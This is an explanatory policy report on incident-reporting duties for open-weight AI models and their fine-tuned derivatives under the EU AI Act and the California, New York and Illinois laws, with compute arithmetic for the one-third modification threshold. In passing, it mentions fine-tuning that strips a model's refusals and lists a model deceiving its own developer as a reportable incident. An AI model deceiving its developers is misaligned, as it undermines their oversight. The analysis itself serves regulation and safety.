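# Who Must Report Dangerous Capabilities Found in Open-Weight and Fine-Tuned AI Models

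## Open weights, derivatives and the question of who reports

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Once a company or research group publishes one, other people change it. They teach it a new language, adapt it to legal or medical text, or remove its tendency to refuse certain requests. A changed copy is a derivative. The person or company that makes it is a modifier if it has no tie to the original developer, which trained the original model. Sometimes a derivative can do something that the model it was made from could not or would not do. If that ability could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, it is a dangerous capability, and public authorities have good reason to want to know about it early.

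The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois require some AI developers to report some kinds of incident to a government body. All four laws place the duty on whoever trained the model or put it on the market. Once the weights are published, other people can run and alter the model. They may have no duty to report what they find, and whoever does have the duty may well not know about it.

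### Weights and their publication

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them gradually, over billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), until the model predicts text well. Later training shapes how the model answers, including what it declines to answer.

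A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Customers send text and get text back, but never hold the model. Or the company can publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the company's knowledge and change the weights however they like.

These laws still apply when a model's weights are published. California's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to third parties for modification or copying. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise treat a first upload to a public repository, for download in the EU, as placing the model on the market. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models with systemic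 risk, the Act's top tier, whose providers must report incidents.

### How people make derivatives

Fine-tuning is the most common way to modify a model. The modifier continues training on a relatively small set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with the desired answers, which can improve a skill or stop the model from refusing certain requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule or a second model grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Continued pre-training resumes the first stage of training with a large body of new text, perhaps millions of scientific papers, to add knowledge.

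Merging involves little or no training. The modifier averages or otherwise combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, hoping to get the strengths of each. Quantisation stores every weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It usually reduces performance slightly and adds no new ability, but it lets more people run the model.

Distillation, in which someone trains a second model (the student) on the outputs of a first, is an awkward case. Unless the student began as a copy of an open-weight model, no weights have passed between the two and the student is not strictly a derivative, but it may still acquire the first model's abilities.

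The difference affects the computation totals on which the laws rely. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who merges models must count the computation used to train all the combined weights towards the new model's total. Anyone who distils a model need not count the computation used to train the parent, but must count the computation used to generate the parent's outputs if those outputs are not publicly accessible. A model distilled from a very large parent can therefore have a low total.

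### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. The European Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. For many large language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

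C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token forward through the network takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which calculates how to correct the weights, takes about four more.

One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Suppose a modifier fine-tunes all of that model's weights on 100 million tokens. Because the parameter count is the same in both calculations, compute scales with the number of tokens, and the fine-tuning uses about one 33,000th of the original training compute.

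The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts either method, or any other, if the developer judges the estimate accurate to within 30 per cent.

The model in the example is tiny by current standards. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times that model's training compute, and the three state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commission adds a relative test for derivatives, which makes a modifier a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

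### What the original developer loses and keeps

A company that runs its model only on its own servers handles every request itself, so it can keep and search usage logs, notice that one customer keeps asking about the same pathogen, and close the account. If a flaw turns up, the company can patch the model for all users at once. It can also suspend the service while it investigates, or withdraw the model permanently.

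The developer of an open-weight model has little control over copies that others have downloaded. It receives no logs from other people's machines. It can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. Removing the files from a repository stops new downloads from that page but does not affect existing copies, including any that users have posted elsewhere. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but the developer still has to find the person who breaks it.

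The developer still knows a good deal about the model after releasing it. It knows what data it trained the model on and what it filtered out, how much compute it used, and how its safety training works, which helps it anticipate how someone might undo that training. It has the results of its own tests, which may include deliberate attempts to make the model dangerous by fine-tuning it. If it sells hosted access to the same model, it also has logs of that use. It can read public sources such as research papers, news reports and the pages where modifiers describe their work, and it can download a worrying derivative and test it. But it learns what happens outside its own servers only if it goes looking or someone tells it.

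### Who might find out

Whoever modifies a model often has the first chance to notice a new capability, because they chose the training data and presumably had a goal in mind. But many modifiers are individuals or small teams that never test for biological or cyber risks, and a few may want the model to have dangerous capabilities.

Most derivatives reach the public through a hosting platform, a site such as Hugging Face that stores model files for download. The platform's operator knows who uploaded a model and how many people downloaded it, but not what they did with it afterward. Under the Commission's guidelines, when one company develops a model and uploads it to another's repository, the provider is the developer, not the platform.

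A deployer uses a model in a product or in its own operations. Because it has users, it may have the usage logs that the original developer gave up by releasing the weights. Outside evaluators, such as academics, security firms and non-profit organisations, test models that other people built. They are among the most likely to find a dangerous capability because they are looking for one. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute do similar work with public money. When one of these institutes finds a dangerous capability, part of the government already knows about it, but the authority that enforces the reporting rules may not.

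The roles overlap in practice. A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells the result as a chatbot is both modifier and deployer, and a platform that both stores models and runs them for customers sees some of how they are used.

### Four questions for any reporting rule

Suppose a small company fine-tunes an open-weight model on virology papers and posts the result online. Six months later, a university laboratory tests it and finds that it can guide a novice through laboratory steps that normally require an expert. Nobody has come to harm. Whether anyone must tell an authority depends on whom the rule binds, which models it covers, which events trigger it, and what someone must know before the duty applies.

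The AI Act binds the provider, meaning the person who develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The state laws bind the frontier developer, meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the laws' compute threshold. The laboratory in the example is neither the provider nor the frontier developer of the derivative. All three state laws also provide a channel for members of the public to report an incident, but they do not require anyone to use it.

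All three state laws require a frontier developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". The original model clearly qualifies if it is large enough. It is much less clear whether a copy fine-tuned by a stranger is still one of "its" models, and the developer's duty to report incidents involving that copy depends heavily on the answer.

Whether a report is required also depends on what happened. EU providers must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by a list of harms. The state laws use the term critical safety incident and list four kinds. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* calls the Californian and New York definitions identical, and Illinois uses the same list. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or some other actual harm, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer. A laboratory's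 finding that a model could help make a weapon doesn't fit easily into any of them. The California legislature's explanation of why reporting matters is broader than the definition it enacted, since its findings mention the need to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

Finally, the reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. In California, it starts to run when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier, once it has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. These rules matter more for open weights than for hosted models, because the deadline cannot start to run while the developer has heard nothing about the incident.

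### The laws, their dates and their deadlines

The AI Act's obligations for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's published answers on the guidelines. That is a long grace period, especially for open weights, because old models stay in circulation and people keep modifying them.

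The Commission could not enforce the obligations for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and include evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

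The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes, none of which moves the dates for the rules on models. The amendment also directs serious incident reports about certain AI systems to the AI Office, including systems whose provider also built the underlying model. This reporting duty is separate from the one for models.

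California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced much of it on 27 March 2026, according to law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027.

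The final text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no compute-cost test and uses the same casualty threshold as California, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, instead describe the New York law as having a $100 million compute-cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties.

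All three states set a shorter reporting deadline for emergencies. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. According to the Wiley Rein alert, developers in New York must still file the ordinary report.

| Law | In application from | Who receives the report | Ordinary deadline | Text or official summary |
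|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 (enforcement powers from 2 August 2026) | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | New York State Senate |
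| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Illinois General Assembly |

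## When EU law treats a modifier as the provider of a new model

Under the AI Act, only the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk has to report serious incidents involving a model. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model therefore has to report only if the law treats them as the provider of a new model and that new model also has systemic risk. The Act contains no test for when a modifier becomes a provider, but the European Commission supplied one in its guidelines of July 2025. The modification must change the model significantly, and the usual sign is that it used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present.

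### What the Act requires first

Fine-tuning might count as developing a model, which is the first half of the Act's definition of a provider, but Article 3(3) does not specify how much change is required. The closest guidance is in Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which notes that general-purpose models "may be further modified or fine-tuned into new models" but does not specify when a modified model counts as new.

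Some modifiers fall outside these rules however much compute they use. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, making a model available on the market means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if the supplier charges nothing. A start-up that gives away a derivative to attract customers is probably doing that, while a student who posts one as a hobby may well not be. The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Hobbyists and academics make many derivatives, so these limits could exclude many modifiers.

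The derivative must also be a general-purpose model, which Article 3(63) defines by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Commission's indicator is training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A fine-tuned chatbot will normally qualify. A model that works only with proteins does not meet the indicator, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should widen it to include such models.

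The 2026 amendments did not change the definitions of provider and general-purpose model or the presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines also seem unchanged since publication. The ESM3 paper, from May 2026, still asked the Commission to revise them.

### A significant change, and a third of the compute

The European Commission started from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes "aiming to modify its original performance, purpose or type". By analogy, the Commission decided that a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Any one of these is enough. On this wording, fine-tuning could count if it made a model far more useful to someone building a weapon, even if the model became no more versatile.

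A significant change in a model is hard to measure. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two approaches. A regulator can compare the behaviour of the original and modified models directly, using either their capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Or it can use a proxy from the modification process, such as the amount of compute or data. According to the European Commission (2025), the series that includes this study informed the guidelines.

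The Commission chose the compute proxy, with an "indicative criterion" that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It expects a significant change at that level partly because a modification that large will probably have used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content. The altered properties may also matter to authorities and to companies that build on the model. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission considers that its provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how so large a modification will change the risk, so somebody else should have to assess it.

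The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover modest changes to very large models but not drastic changes to small ones.

The compute that counts towards the third depends on the model's tier. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For a model with systemic risk, it counts more broadly, including compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible. If a modifier generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The modifier can leave out tests of the finished model, failed experiments and the training of a separate reward model (a model that grades another model's answers). The broader count could matter a good deal for reinforcement learning, which uses much of its compute to generate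 attempts.

The compute criterion is poorly suited to model merging. Averaging the weights of two models takes almost no compute, yet the merged model's total includes the compute used to train both. The Commission does not explain whether the second model's training counts as compute "used for the modification". If it does, anyone who merges two models of similar size easily passes the one-third threshold; otherwise, almost no one who merges models will pass it.

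### The arithmetic of ordinary fine-tuning

Take an open-weight model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning the parameters that it uses for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives its training compute:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model's training compute is just over the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, so the model is presumed to have systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. A third of that compute is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

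Now suppose a modifier fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is one 200,000th of the original training compute. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train on

(4 × 10²⁴) ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹² tokens,

or 6.7 trillion, about 67,000 times as many. For this kind of fine-tuning, then, a modifier crosses the line when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

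Only an organisation able to train its own large model could meet this criterion. The European Commission calls it "primarily forward-looking" and expects more modifiers to meet it as they use more compute. For now, the criterion deliberately excludes nearly all fine-tuning. In its published answers on the guidelines, the Commission describes the high threshold as a way to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden.

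### When the modifier does not know the original compute

The Commission set two substitute thresholds for modifiers who cannot calculate a third of the original model's compute because they cannot be expected to know that compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Otherwise, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²².

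These substitutes can be far stricter than the ordinary rule:

| Original model's training compute | Systemic risk presumed? | Line if the modifier knows the figure | Line if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | No | 1 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

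For the largest model in the table, the threshold is 30 times higher when the modifier knows the original model's compute figure. Two companies could each spend 10²⁵ FLOP on the same modification of that model and produce identical derivatives. The company that has the figure would stay well below the threshold, while the one that cannot estimate it would become the provider of a model with systemic risk.

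The gap is even wider for models just below the top tier. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold that applies to a modifier is 90 times lower when the training compute is unknown than when it is known.

With open weights, the modifier can usually count the parameters in the downloaded files. The number of training tokens is harder to find, because the files do not contain it and the developer may keep it secret. The Act also does not clearly entitle the modifier to the compute figure. According to the Commission's answers, information on computational resources belongs in the technical documentation that providers keep for the AI Office. Separate documentation for companies that build on the model covers such things as its architecture and training data, but the Commission does not list compute among its contents.

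Large modifiers can therefore face a lower threshold when the original developer withholds its compute figure than when it publishes it. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), compliance professionals who advise or run businesses using AI complain that downstream companies may struggle to measure the threshold at all. None of this affects a hobbyist using 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP, because even the lowest substitute threshold is hundreds of times higher.

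### What a new provider has to do

When a modifier becomes a provider, Recital 109 limits its obligations to the modification. The European Commission applies this limit to four documents. The technical documentation for the authorities and the information for downstream companies only need to cover the changes. The copyright policy and the public summary of training content only need to cover the data used for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

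If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the new model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the deadline can pass before the run finishes. The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the modifier calculated it.

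The modifier can argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk, for example because it is much less capable than the most advanced models. The modifier must supply evidence for this, and its obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot rely on safeguards that it has added or plans to add, because in the Commission's view a model that needs them still poses the risk.

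A modifier of this kind must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It is less clear whether recital 109 narrows these duties. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) describes modifiers' obligations in general as limited to the modification. But the Commission states that limit only for documentation and copyright, and requires modifiers of top-tier models to meet the systemic-risk obligations without mentioning any limit. Not limiting these obligations seems the only workable approach. Nobody can test a fine-tuning run for biological risk separately from the model it produced, and the Commission involves the modifier because the original provider could not foresee the new risk.

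A modifier can also become the provider of a top-tier model when the original model was below that tier. Suppose the original model used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the modifier adds 3.5 × 10²⁴. The added compute is more than a third of the original, so the modifier is a provider. The Commission counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that training starts from, so the new model's total is 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ threshold for the presumption.

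A smaller modification of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP still brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the threshold for the presumption, but it uses only a sixth of the original model's compute, so the modifier is not a provider under the compute criterion. The original developer's own model is still below 10²⁵ FLOP. The derivative would then have enough compute for the law to presume systemic risk, but apparently nobody would have to notify the Commission about it.

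### The developer's own later training

The one-third threshold applies only when an outsider modifies the model. When the original developer trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much compute the extra training takes. Under this approach, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes all later development by the provider or on its behalf, before and after release.

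Under the Commission's preliminary approach of April 2025, a developer's own modification would also have created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. That was a third of the compute at which the Commission then proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose. A developer that updated a large model every few weeks might have had to treat each update as a new model. As Orrick notes in its comparison of the draft with the final text, the Commission now applies the threshold only to downstream actors.

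A broad concept of the model keeps responsibility for modified versions with the company that made them. This is sensible because a provider of a top-tier model must assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle, and can't avoid that duty by giving an update a new name. The Commission also points out that developers routinely distil, quantise and merge their own models, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

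Who trains a model further can matter more than how the training changes it. If the original developer continues training its model with half the original compute, it still has the same model and the same obligations. If an unconnected company does the same training, it has a new model and becomes its provider. If that company uses only a quarter of the original compute, it doesn't take on the original developer's obligations and, under the usual test, has none of its own.

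Several developers let customers fine-tune a model through a programming interface but keep the weights themselves, so it can be unclear who modified the model. The Commission decides such cases individually and regards control over the weights as an important factor. There is little doubt when the modifier has downloaded the weights, since it controls its own copy.

The lifecycle rule also affects timing, because the extension to August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025 covers a model's whole lifecycle. But an outsider that crosses the threshold after August 2025 appears to place a new model on the market and to have no extension. Before the guidelines were final, the law firm Simmons & Simmons called the likely result farcical in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, because claimants could sue the modifier while the extension still protected the original developer.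 The firm asked the Commission to settle the point. The final guidelines have no special provision for derivatives of these older models, and Endal and colleagues still listed the question as open in November 2025.

### Open-source licences

Not every open-weight model qualifies for the Act's open-source exemption. A provider whose model qualifies does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for downstream companies, and if it is based outside the EU, it does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

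To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use, and its licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly, so some models that anyone can download will not qualify. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement from companies with more than a certain number of monthly users. Charging for access also disqualifies a model, even if academics can use it free and only businesses pay. A licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

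A modifier that becomes a provider can use the open-source exemption for its own derivative, unless the derivative has systemic risk. The original model's licence does not by itself determine whether the derivative qualifies, because a free and open-source licence may allow modifiers to redistribute their versions under closed terms.

The open-source exemption does not affect incident reporting, because models with systemic risk cannot use it. A company that publishes such a model under the most permissive licence has the same reporting duty as one that keeps its weights secret.

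### Originals that exclude the EU

If a developer supplies a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product that it sells in the EU, the Commission normally treats the developer as the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded use of the model in the EU, including its integration into systems meant for the EU market, the company that builds it into its product becomes the provider.

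This route does not depend on compute. A small firm could download an excluded model, fine-tune it lightly on a few thousand examples, sell it in Europe as part of a chatbot and become the provider. If the original model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the firm would presumably also take on the systemic-risk obligations. It could not easily rely on recital 109, because its status as provider would come from bringing the whole model to the EU market, not from modifying it. This would be a heavy burden for a small company, which therefore has good reason to read the licence before downloading a model.

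The Commission addresses only companies that build the excluded model into a system, not someone who lightly fine-tunes such a model and reposts the weights for download in the EU. That person has not built a system, and the modification is too small to make them a provider under the compute criterion. The Act's definition of a distributor covers those who pass on other people's AI systems but does not mention models.

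### How firm the one-third line is

Modifiers would like to know whether staying below a third keeps them safe. The Commission has given them two slightly different answers.

In its published answers, the European Commission tells modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it specifies as using more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Someone who read only that page could reasonably treat the figure as a fixed boundary.

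Under the guidelines, the actual test is whether the modification caused a significant change, and the compute figure only indicates that it did. Law firms draw the same distinction. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* calls the figure an "indicative rule of thumb" and the change itself the core test. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a general presumption above that figure, with the degree of change still assessed case by case. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that factors other than compute could make a change significant.

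Another part of the guidelines also supports the cautious reading. The Commission uses an indicative criterion to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it explains that a model can qualify below the compute threshold or fail to qualify above it. The more natural conclusion is that the criterion for modifiers allows exceptions too, because the Commission also calls it indicative and insists that every case needs its own assessment. However, the Commission doesn't explain this for modifiers, and a modifier's lawyer might argue that the omission was deliberate.

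Hacker and Holweg (2025), cited by Endal and colleagues, would go further. They count fine-tuning, distillation and jailbreaking by altering a model's parameters as substantial modifications, because these can change a model's behaviour or risks. Jailbreaking here means removing the restrictions on what a model will do, and it may take very little compute. Endal and colleagues leave open whether such changes shift obligations under the Act. They describe a cautious approach, in which a company documents every adaptation as though the obligations applied, and a more pragmatic one, in which it assumes they apply only if an adaptation crosses the compute threshold or clearly alters the model's behaviour, generality or risk profile.

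The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission alone enforces the rules for models, though, and has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines. A modifier below the threshold can probably expect the Commission not to take action against it, especially given how Commission officials have publicly described the threshold. The modifier would have less protection in a private lawsuit, because a court could apply the Act directly and decide for itself what counts as a new model.

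The Commission has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines as technology and the market develop, and it can do so without asking Parliament or the member states. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, later answers from the AI Office link responsibility to the level of modification and to "operational control over the resulting system". The AI Office also prefers to discuss compliance with companies before using its formal powers.

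So a small modification can legally count as a significant change, even though the Commission has given modifiers good reason to assume otherwise. Experiments with fine-tuning have shown that small modifications sometimes have large effects. A modifier who removed a model's refusals, or trained it to help with virology, might therefore be a provider under the wording of the main test but not under the indicator. Most such modifiers would not realize that they might be providers.

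The Commission can also designate a dangerous derivative as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, even if the model's compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. But the resulting obligations fall on the model's provider. If the modifier has not been treated as one, the Commission must first conclude that the change was significant enough to make the modifier a provider, or find someone else to hold responsible.

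### Several small modifications in a row

Modified models are often modified again. The Commission's test compares one modification with one original model and does not specify how to treat a series of modifications.

Orrick raises the case of a modifier that changes the same model repeatedly until its modifications together exceed the one-third threshold. The guidelines do not settle whether the modifications should be added together. Orrick points to the Commission's emphasis on responsibility over a model's whole lifecycle, and to recital 111, under which a model's cumulative compute includes fine-tuning. Both are reasons to add them together. It would also be odd if a company could avoid becoming a provider by splitting one training run into several smaller ones.

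Modifications by a series of unconnected companies are a harder case. Suppose one company modifies the 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP model using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the original compute, and publishes the result. Another company then does the same to that derivative. Together they have used half as much compute as the original developer, and the final model may differ greatly from the first, but neither company has exceeded the threshold. Making the second company responsible for the first company's work would be harsh, especially if it did not know how much compute the first had used. But counting each company's compute separately allows a model to change almost without limit and never acquire a new provider.

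### What is a "model"?

If a modification is too small to make the modifier a provider, the derivative might still be the original developer's model, for which the original developer would be responsible, or it might be a different model with no provider. The Act does not settle this because it never defines "AI model". It defines "AI system", and it defines "general-purpose AI model" as an AI model with certain properties.

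In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents. They found few definitions of "model", and these often depended on the definition of "system". Citing Holtman and Chin (2025), they warn that without a definition it is unclear whether some modified models escape regulation. For today's neural networks, they propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and treating an interface and any other connected components as part of the system.

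That would help with one common uncertainty, because a company that only adds a search tool or an output filter, or writes new instructions for a chatbot, would be changing the system but not the model. It would not settle how to treat changes to the weights. Taken literally, it would mean that even a minute of fine-tuning produces a different model, because the parameters change. The Commission has taken nearly the opposite view of the developer's own updates, treating the model as the same one no matter how many times the developer changes its weights.

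The main argument for treating a lightly modified derivative as the original model is based on the significant-change test. If only a significant change creates a new model, then a model with a minor change must still be the original, which already has a provider. This reading avoids leaving the derivative without a provider.

The wording of the Act and the guidelines counts, at least in part, against holding the original provider responsible for every modification below the threshold. The original provider did not develop the derivative in its final form or place that version on the market under its own name. When the European Commission describes the lifecycle of a model, it includes only development by the provider or on its behalf, and it adds that "different considerations apply" when someone else modifies the model. Those considerations are the rules on when the modifier becomes a provider,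 and none of them makes the original provider responsible for everything below the threshold.

The original provider still has to consider such derivatives in advance. The Commission makes modifiers responsible for large modifications because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how these will change the risk. This implies, though the Commission does not say so, that the provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller modifications and should include them in its own risk assessment. For an open-weight model, that would mean testing what happens when someone cheaply fine-tunes it to remove its refusals or add specialist knowledge. The original provider can have this duty whether or not the law also treats someone else's derivative as its model.

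## How much a model can change below the one-third threshold

The one-third threshold can pick out dangerous derivatives only if dangerous changes take a lot of compute, and many apparently don't. A small amount of training can greatly improve a particular skill, or make a model answer requests it used to refuse. Giving a model dangerous expertise it never had seems harder, though researchers have tested this less.

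### What a little training can buy

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, because the techniques help with different tasks. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 60 per cent on a test, and a new technique raises its score to 70 per cent. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to score 70 per cent, the gain is C′ ÷ C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on this test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

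Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original. Some of the estimates were:

| Technique | Extra training as a share of the original | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions with a web browser (WebGPT) | about 0.01% | more than 13 on a question-answering test |
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | about 0.1% | more than 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates |
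| Following instructions (InstructGPT) | about 0.3% | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 2.5% | about 10 on a range of tests |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 10% | about 5 in science and engineering, more than 67 in maths |

Even the last of these used less than a third of the compute that would make a modifier a provider.

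The figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and often had only enough data for a lower bound. They have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 20 on one test doesn't make a model better at everything. A modifier today would probably gain less from the same techniques, because developers now apply many of them before release.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, provides a later and much larger example. It used reinforcement learning to turn its general model DeepSeek-V3 into DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, a preliminary version called R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, R1 itself took about 80 hours on the same number, and preparing the training data took another 5,000 chip-hours:

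512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 chip-hours

Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on the same type of chip, according to the V3 paper as quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). The extra training was therefore about 5 per cent of the original, or less than 2 per cent without R1-Zero. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, rates V3 level with GPT-4o and the model produced by the extra training level with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Chip-hours are only an approximate guide to FLOP, but the 5 per cent estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than six to reach the one-third threshold. The threshold did not apply to DeepSeek because it was changing its own model. An outside company doing the same work would have used about a sixth of the compute needed to become a provider.

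In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that fine-tuning starts to improve a model's general performance, by about 2 per cent, once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They recommend that US regulators add fine-tuning to a model's compute total when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original. This is less than half the Commission's one-third threshold, which has a different purpose.

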